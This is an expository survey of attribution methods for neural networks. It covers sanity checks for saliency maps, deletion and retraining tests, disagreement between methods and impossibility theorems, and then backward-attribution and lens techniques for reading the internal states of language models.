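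## Tests of whether attributions are faithful

A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph will look right to anyone who expects the classifier to rely on the dog, even if the map was made without using the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no neural network and no training, yet its pictures closely resembled several kinds of saliency map.

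Researchers also have no known correct attribution to compare a map with, except in artificial cases such as the simulated DNA on which Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT. If a map highlights the grass instead of the dog, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may really rely on the grass. For ordinary networks, researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They change the network and check whether the map changes, or they change the picture according to the map and check whether the output changes.

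### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output toward the input, and compared the maps from before and after. A network with random weights recognizes nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. They mainly tested Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, but also small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

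The small network with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) and y = 2·h1 − h2 shows how a heat map can look the same after a network's weights change. Suppose the output weights change from 2 and −1 to 1 and −3. At (3, 1) the output falls from 2 to −4, and the gradient changes from (1, −3) to (−2, −4). Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it moves backward through the network, gives (2, −2) before the change and (1, −1) after it. Software usually rescales a heat map before drawing it, so the two maps would look identical.

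In the real networks, maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, did not change at any stage. A bug exaggerated this last result. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug had kept these maps identical for the early layers, but also found, using separate code, that guided backpropagation still gives the same map when the last layer has random weights.

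After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of a network, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, although the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost immediately when they took the signs into account, but stayed well above zero when they ignored them. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture shows through even if the gradient is random.

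In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. They trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, but the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. For a handwritten zero, however, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, though the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

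### Why some maps redraw the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture, whichever category it is supposed to explain. The argument concerns one small patch of the picture at a time:

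1. The first layer compares the patch with many random filters. The ReLU keeps only the filters that match the patch to some degree, meaning that their weighted sum is positive.
2. On the way back, guided backpropagation adds up these filters and discards any with a negative signal from above. Every remaining filter therefore enters the sum with a positive weight.
3. The filters point in random directions except that all of them lean toward the patch. Their other components cancel, and what remains is proportional to the patch.

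The plain gradient also keeps the negative signals, so the filters enter the sum with random signs and the result is noise. The deconvnet gives noise in this network too, because it includes filters that did not match the patch. But if the network has max-pooling, the recorded switches mostly point to filters that did match, and the deconvnet starts to reproduce the picture too. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues got no recognizable structure from the deconvnet in a network without pooling.

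The cancellation works well because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors are needed to keep the error below 0.1. When the first layer instead connected every neuron to the whole picture, 70,000 neurons gave a worse reconstruction than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes this only in part. Trained filters respond only to some patches, such as those with edges, so guided backpropagation reproduces a filtered version of the picture. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, maps for two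 randomly chosen categories also differed far more with the gradient than with the other two methods.

Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in relevance propagation. The positive-only rule passes relevance down through each layer by multiplying it by a table of non-negative numbers. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one quarter to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the first neuron is divided as follows:

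| Layers passed | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

If the relevance starts on the second neuron, the columns swap. After ten layers the two starting points give almost the same result, so the map barely depends on which output it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative tables behave this way under mild conditions. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a picture of both animals.

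Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. They started the backward pass from random relevance values and checked whether the results pointed in the same direction. The results aligned almost completely for nearly all the modified rules, including the αβ rule with its common setting of α = 2 and β = −1. They did not align for the basic relevance rule, which equals gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT's results did not align either, because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's results also aligned.

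Using the basic rule for the last layers and the αβ rule for the convolutional ones helps only partly. In VGG-16, the last layers could then make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but the detail within each region stayed the same. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most ImageNet pictures show a single object, so a map that always outlines the main object looks correct.

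### Objections to the randomization test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder and four of his coauthors had helped invent relevance propagation, which does badly on the test, but their objections don't depend on that.

A method scores well on the test when its two maps differ greatly, and noisy maps reliably do. Binder and colleagues proved that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score on the usual similarity measure. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success on the test may come from being noisy.

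Randomizing layers also leaves part of a network's computation intact. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the category scores before and after were still clearly correlated because much of the signal had bypassed the layer, so a faithful map should also stay similar. Even without skip connections, the neurons with the largest activations below the randomized layers will probably still contribute most to the output, so parts of the map should remain.

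One group of researchers ran experiments that ranked attribution methods in the opposite order from the randomization test. They blurred the 30 regions of each picture that a method scored highest, one by one, and measured how much the classifier's output fell. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the output fell more when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several relevance rules than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

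Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. They put a digit and a shape in each picture, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

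These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Guided backpropagation shows which parts of a picture get through the trained filters, and a network whose task depends only on the digit can learn to filter out the shape. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps similarly, as the input information that the network uses rather than as scores for each pixel. Blurring that information will lower the output. But the objections to randomized networks can't explain why a fully trained classifier gets the same map for "cat" and for "dog". The modified rules remain unsuitable for explaining why the classifier chose one category over another.

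Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should change an explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not which of two responsive methods is better.

### Deleting pixels

The blurring experiment is one version of the deletion test, which removes the pixels with the highest scores first and records how fast the classifier's output falls. A faster fall counts as evidence of a better map. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels with the highest scores first.

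Removing pixels produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and accuracy had fallen mainly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the original network.

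Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. They tested it on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only 4 of which carried information about the label. A ranking that put the 12 useless numbers first looked good in the ordinary deletion test because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until the useful numbers began to be deleted.

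Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, training five new networks for every condition. Deleting the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance. Both tended to select whole objects, while the other methods selected pixels scattered over the picture.

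Gradients may score worse than guessing on this test even if they correctly identify the pixels the original network used. Neighboring pixels carry much of the same information, so accuracy may not fall until all the redundant pixels are deleted. The retrained network may also use different features. If the original classifier recognized cars by their wheels, a new one trained on cars without wheels could learn to use the windows, and a map that correctly pointed to the wheels would score poorly. A new network can also learn from the shape of the deleted regions, since deleting an object's edges leaves its outline. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits. They consider a drop in accuracy good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret.

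ROAR also favors blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Smoothing alone raised the score of another method's maps to the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found the same bias in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test that avoids retraining by replacing the removed pixels with more natural values. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore have scored well partly because their maps cover whole objects.

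### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often run several methods on the same prediction and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered disagreements between methods. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They paid little attention to the scores themselves, which different methods express on different scales.

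Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. For a network that used seven facts about criminal defendants to predict whether they would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, or almost no relationship. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger regions instead of pixels, was 0.90.

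Some of this disagreement is expected. On the data about defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how a small change in each input affects the output, while the second divides the output among the inputs. In the small network at (3, 1), the gradient of (1, −3) ranks x2 as more important, while the integrated-gradients scores of 4.5 and −2.5 rank x1 higher. Both results are correct, but someone who only wants to know which input mattered more gets two different answers.

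Few practitioners had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of them, in 86 percent of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. Agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, however, because the methods can share a fault. Guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule, for instance, both tend to outline the main object.

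### What complete attributions cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of methods, a positive score does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not reliably show that the feature makes no difference, although people often read scores this way. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values relative to a set of baseline examples. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the (average) baseline output. It is linear, in the sense used here, if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

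The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It further assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks can represent.

Four models with a single input x illustrate the problem. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Because x is the only input, completeness alone determines its score.

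| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | If x rises slightly above 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| 4x − 6·max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| x + 10·max(0, 0.5 − x) | 5 | 1 | −4 | rises |

The first three models have the same score but each responds differently to a change in x. The first and last are identical for every x above 0.5, yet their scores have opposite signs. The same models work as counterexamples when there are more inputs. If the output depends only on x, linearity guarantees that the other inputs don't affect the score of x.

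The theorem states this as a limit on guessing. Suppose that a user must decide from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls near the input. Let specificity be the chance of recognizing a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognizing a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. Then, for every possible decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No way of using the scores can guarantee a better result. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

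This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and checked the scores against the networks' actual responses to changes in one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets. No method did much better on the three image data sets, but each feature there was a single pixel. People read heat maps by region, so the image results are less informative about ordinary use.

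Despite the theorem, the scores still divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is all that completeness requires. For a linear model, they also give the right direction of change. The plain gradient is not complete, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, they recommend making the change and running the model again. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for every pixel of a photograph at once.

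Correlated features cause a separate problem. If two features carry the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (placing every feature above or below every other). *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

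### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers now often report a deletion test and a randomization test alongside their heat maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies both tests to a classifier of hand signs. As pixels were deleted in the order Grad-CAM ranked them, the probability of the predicted sign averaged 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random deletion. When the last layers were given random weights, the maps became nearly uniform. These results show that the maps depend on the trained network and mark a region that matters. But random deletion is a weak baseline, and a program that only located the hand would probably beat it too. Each cell of the map also covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the fingers.

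Deletion scores also depend on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted category or the correct one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients passes by design.

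Some new methods learn to rank the parts of a picture by importance, so they could be trained to do well on the test itself. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports good deletion and insertion results for such a method on vision transformers, and adds ROAD and other measures to check that the gains don't just reflect the training objective. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion results separately from how well the maps locate objects. A map can locate an object correctly and still be unfaithful if the classifier relies on the surroundings.

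In the most direct recent test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthens or weakens 116 features inside a language model and compares the effects with the features' attribution scores, computed from small classifiers. The features were found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For a classifier with a hidden layer, the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the effect and no significant correlation with its direction. For a linear classifier, these methods did no better on direction, while the classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with it.

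## Backward attribution inside language models

A ReLU network only adds activations and sets some of them to zero. A transformer also multiplies activations by one another and divides them by their overall size. The older rules for tracing an output backward handle neither of these operations correctly. Researchers have adapted relevance propagation to handle both, and now use it to score neurons and other internal units as well as the words of a prompt.

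### Division, multiplication and attention

Before most of its layers, a transformer normalizes the list of numbers that represents a token, usually by dividing it by its root mean square. For the list (1, 7), the mean of the squares is 25, so the divisor is 5 and the result is (0.2, 1.4). Gradient times input attributes −0.028 of the 1.4 to the 1 and 0.028 to the 7, which add up to zero. This holds for every list, because multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor leaves the normalized result unchanged. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in treating the divisor as a constant, so that the whole 1.4 is attributed to the 7.

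Gradient times input assigns too much relevance when a network multiplies two values. In 3 · 4 = 12, the gradient with respect to the 3 is 4, so the 3 gets a relevance of 12. The 4 also gets 12, and the total of 24 is twice the output. AttnLRP halves the relevance, so each factor gets 6. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same result, since the product is zero if either factor is missing.

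A weakness of the halving rule is that its result depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network computes 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different attributions, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to rule out.

Products like these occur throughout attention and in every gated neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums. An attention unit multiplies a "query" from the current position by a "key" from each earlier word. Softmax turns the results into weights, and the unit multiplies each word's "value", the information it passes on, by that word's weight. An earlier version of relevance propagation treated the attention weights as constants, so only the values received relevance. AttnLRP also sends relevance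 back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. Some early versions applied their rules only in the attention layers, not the MLP layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 2 7B with a text version of the deletion test. They replaced the tokens of Wikipedia passages with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. They took a larger area to mean more faithful scores. AttnLRP scored 10.93, a method that combines attention weights with gradients 9.79, the version with constant attention weights 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. Text with replaced tokens is as unnatural as a photograph with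 deleted pixels, so this test has the same weakness as other deletion tests. They also ran integrated gradients with only 20 steps, the low end of what its inventors found necessary.

### From words to neurons

The backward pass also gives every neuron a relevance score on its way to the input. Achtibat and colleagues computed these scores for Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responded most strongly to sentences about cold weather, and its output weights favored words such as "freezing". The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron in layer 18 that favored words about sweets. The model then placed ice bears in "the candy store". This shows that the two changes together can redirect the answer, but not how much the cold-weather neuron mattered by itself. An amplified neuron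 may also have effects that it never has at its normal activations.

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is patching: copying its activation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each neuron, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. Relevance patching, or RelP, estimates all these effects in one backward pass. Let x be the original input, x′ an altered version of it, and m the quantity to explain, such as the logit of an answer. The score of a neuron is

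(activation on x − activation on x′) · gradient of m with respect to the neuron

Before computing the gradient, RelP simplifies the nonlinear operations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these rules for the Llama models:

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | x divided by its root mean square | hold the divisor fixed |
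| Activation function (SiLU) | x · σ(x) | hold σ(x) fixed |
| Attention | sum of weight · value | hold the weights fixed |
| Gated neuron | product of two signals | halve the gradient for each |

Here σ is the sigmoid function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The forward pass stays the same, so every fixed factor keeps the value it had on this input. Because the attention weights are among those factors, RelP can trace what information moved between words but not why the model attended to one word rather than another.

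### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder sentences have another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and 40 more to test them. The quantity m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

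They took the units with the highest scores as the circuit. To test it, they fixed every other unit of the same kind at its average activation and ran the original model, without the simplifications of the backward pass. They used two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with all units fixed) / (m of the full model − m with all units fixed)

completeness = (m with only the circuit fixed − m with all units fixed) / (m of the full model − m with all units fixed)

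A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with all units fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the other units contain little that could replace the circuit. Integrated gradients satisfies a different property that is also called completeness.

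Earlier studies had often used the numbers in the MLP layer's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, as the units of a circuit. Circuits made of neuron activations, taken one step earlier, were about 100 times smaller for the same performance. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function works on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The output weights then mix the activations, so the individual numbers in the layer's output have no such status.

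With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, but RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each position in a sentence. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. It also found smaller circuits when the researchers used zero as the baseline instead of the altered sentences. This matters because most real prompts don't come with a matching altered version.

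Since the tests changed activations in the real model, they give good causal evidence that these neurons control agreement in these sentences. They don't show that 200 neurons are sufficient on their own, because the attention layers kept running normally, and those layers are needed to carry information from the subject to the verb. The tests also don't show how the neurons work together. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, far too many for a person to examine.

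### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether a circuit can reveal intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this question requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP found 257 neurons with high scores for it. The researchers picked 23 of these that had especially meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

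They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of another state, as one would expect if the group represents the intermediate step. Scaling changed the model's top answer for all six groups except "state". For most of the questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

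These interventions support the roles of the five groups better than the descriptions alone. But the researchers selected 23 neurons by hand, after excluding 12 others from all their circuits, and chose one factor for each group. The remaining 234 high-scoring neurons also contribute to the answer, but the diagram of six groups omits them.

### Attribution graphs and their errors

The Dallas question comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs, which diagram how internal features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers used features rather than neurons as the units. To get them, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layers with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature can contribute to several later layers. With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers,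 the researchers could trace influence backward from feature to feature and look for groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Arora and colleagues found matching groups in a different model without training a transcoder, which suggests the result doesn't depend on the choice of units.

The transcoder's imitation is never exact. Suppose an MLP layer adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and the transcoder's features account for only 1.7. The missing 0.3 goes into an error term, which makes the sum correct for this prompt but has no interpretation, so any influence that flows through it is unexplained. A feature may also give the right total through a different computation from the original layer's, so an attribution graph strictly explains only the replacement model. Experiments on the original model are needed to confirm each step. RelP avoids this error because its units are the model's own neurons,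 but its gradients are also approximations, and a large change to a neuron can have a different effect from the one its score predicts.

### Explaining real mistakes

Agreement and state capitals are convenient tests because researchers already know roughly what the model should compute. Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried backward attribution on mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four ordinary benchmarks (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026). For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. Words with positive relevance favored the mistake over the alternative, and words with negative relevance did the opposite.

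Only about a fifth of the 926 failures fit this format. The researchers required the alternative token to put the model back on a correct path and the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. The share that qualified ranged from 17 percent on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, to 41 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Many failures have no single wrong token because they build up over several steps.

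The researchers could explain most of the qualifying failures in agent tasks, coding and instruction-following from the scores of the input words alone. One prompt asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare and forbade commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma after its first phrase. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance, so the instruction did not count against the mistake, as it did in a larger model. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

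In another case, the instruction affected the model but was outweighed. A prompt told the model to repeat a request and then answer in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of the opening brackets. The words about brackets had substantial negative relevance, but "First" had more positive relevance. An attribution graph of the internal states showed that positive and negative relevance grew at similar rates in the early layers, and that the positive total became larger in the later ones. The output alone would not have shown whether the instruction was ignored or outweighed.

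Even these graphs left many failures on MATH unexplained. In one failure, the model had calculated that 1.0175 to the 20th power begins with 1.4 but then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Tan and colleagues scored whole internal states rather than single neurons, and they suspect that explaining an arithmetic error would require tracing the neurons that do the calculation.

Two of the researchers judged by hand whether each attribution explained a failure. Because they knew the correct answer, and therefore which words ought to have mattered, the success rates may be too high. A separate experiment provides better causal evidence. Masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring words was enough to make the model abandon the wrong token. This shows that the words influenced the choice, but not that the model would then complete the task correctly. All the models had fewer than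 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in wide use.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens translates a model's internal state into words, whereas the methods so far work backward from an output. The simplest version, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate state by the weights that normally turn the final state into logits, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it fails entirely on some models. The tuned lens uses a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output, so it can reveal the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

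The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, dates from July 2026, when Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) appeared alongside the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each pair of input and output numbers. For each layer, Anthropic's researchers computed

J = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(layer's state at position t)

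over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies an internal state h by J, in place of running the remaining layers, and then applies the model's normal last step:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W contains the weights for each token and norm is the final normalization. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. The averaging is essential. A gradient from one prompt depends on what that prompt does with a concept, while the average keeps the effect that is common to many contexts.

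In the two-input network from the first section, the gradients at (3, 1), (1, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 0) are (1, −3), (2, −2), (−1, −1) and (1, −3), and their average is (0.75, −2.25). Multiplying this average by (3, 0) gives 2.25, but the network's output there is 5. At (1, 3) it gives −6 instead of −2. The averaged gradient correctly ranks (3, 0) highest and (1, 3) lowest, but it does not reproduce the computation at any particular input.

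In a large model, the J-lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the internal states, leaving the rest of each state unchanged, the answer changed to 6.

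On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to reach the answer, and that the swaps did not work merely because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

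The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging internal states over prompts that implied the same concept. The lens directions captured only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in these representations. Swapping only that part still changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the much larger remainder. The lens therefore finds a small part of the internal state that strongly affects this kind of reasoning.

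A word can appear in the readout even when the model does not use it for the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the internal states changed the answers to the first two tasks, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. For those two tasks, it must have used other information about the language that the swap did not change. The readout therefore only suggests what the model is using, and an intervention is needed to test it.

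The swaps also failed often. In a test with 16 relationships, such as the capital of a country or the month that follows another, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swaps' strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for small numbers. Each lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic method can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, points out that the lens shows which variables are present, not how the model computes them.

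*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent test on a much older and smaller model, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The test averaged over 30 sequences, and later 150, instead of about 1,000, so it is weak evidence against the method in large models. It is still a reason to be cautious about using the lens on small ones.

### Cleaner readouts from early layers

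In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or errors may build up as gradients pass back through many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests the second explanation by adding relevance-propagation rules to the backward pass. The R-lens uses the same rules as RelP for normalization, activation functions and gated neurons, but leaves attention unchanged. Its averaging and readout are the same as the J-lens's.

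For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first shows it in layer 14. Across several kinds of prompt, the R-lens placed the expected intermediate word among its top ten more often than the J-lens did. The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The smallest models showed no improvement.

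An early "Japan" might only reflect an association with sushi that the model doesn't use to answer. To check this, the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate word from the internal states on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. This supports the claim that the R-lens finds information the model uses, though the test covered only 30 questions of one type. It also shows that at least some of the noise in early layers came from the J-lens rather than from the model.

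Another version, the J++ lens, addresses noise in the average itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens gives every position in the text equal weight, although some have very noisy gradients. They group similar internal states in each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine these with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. They also use the R-lens rules and filter out spurious words. The result is still one table of numbers per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly.

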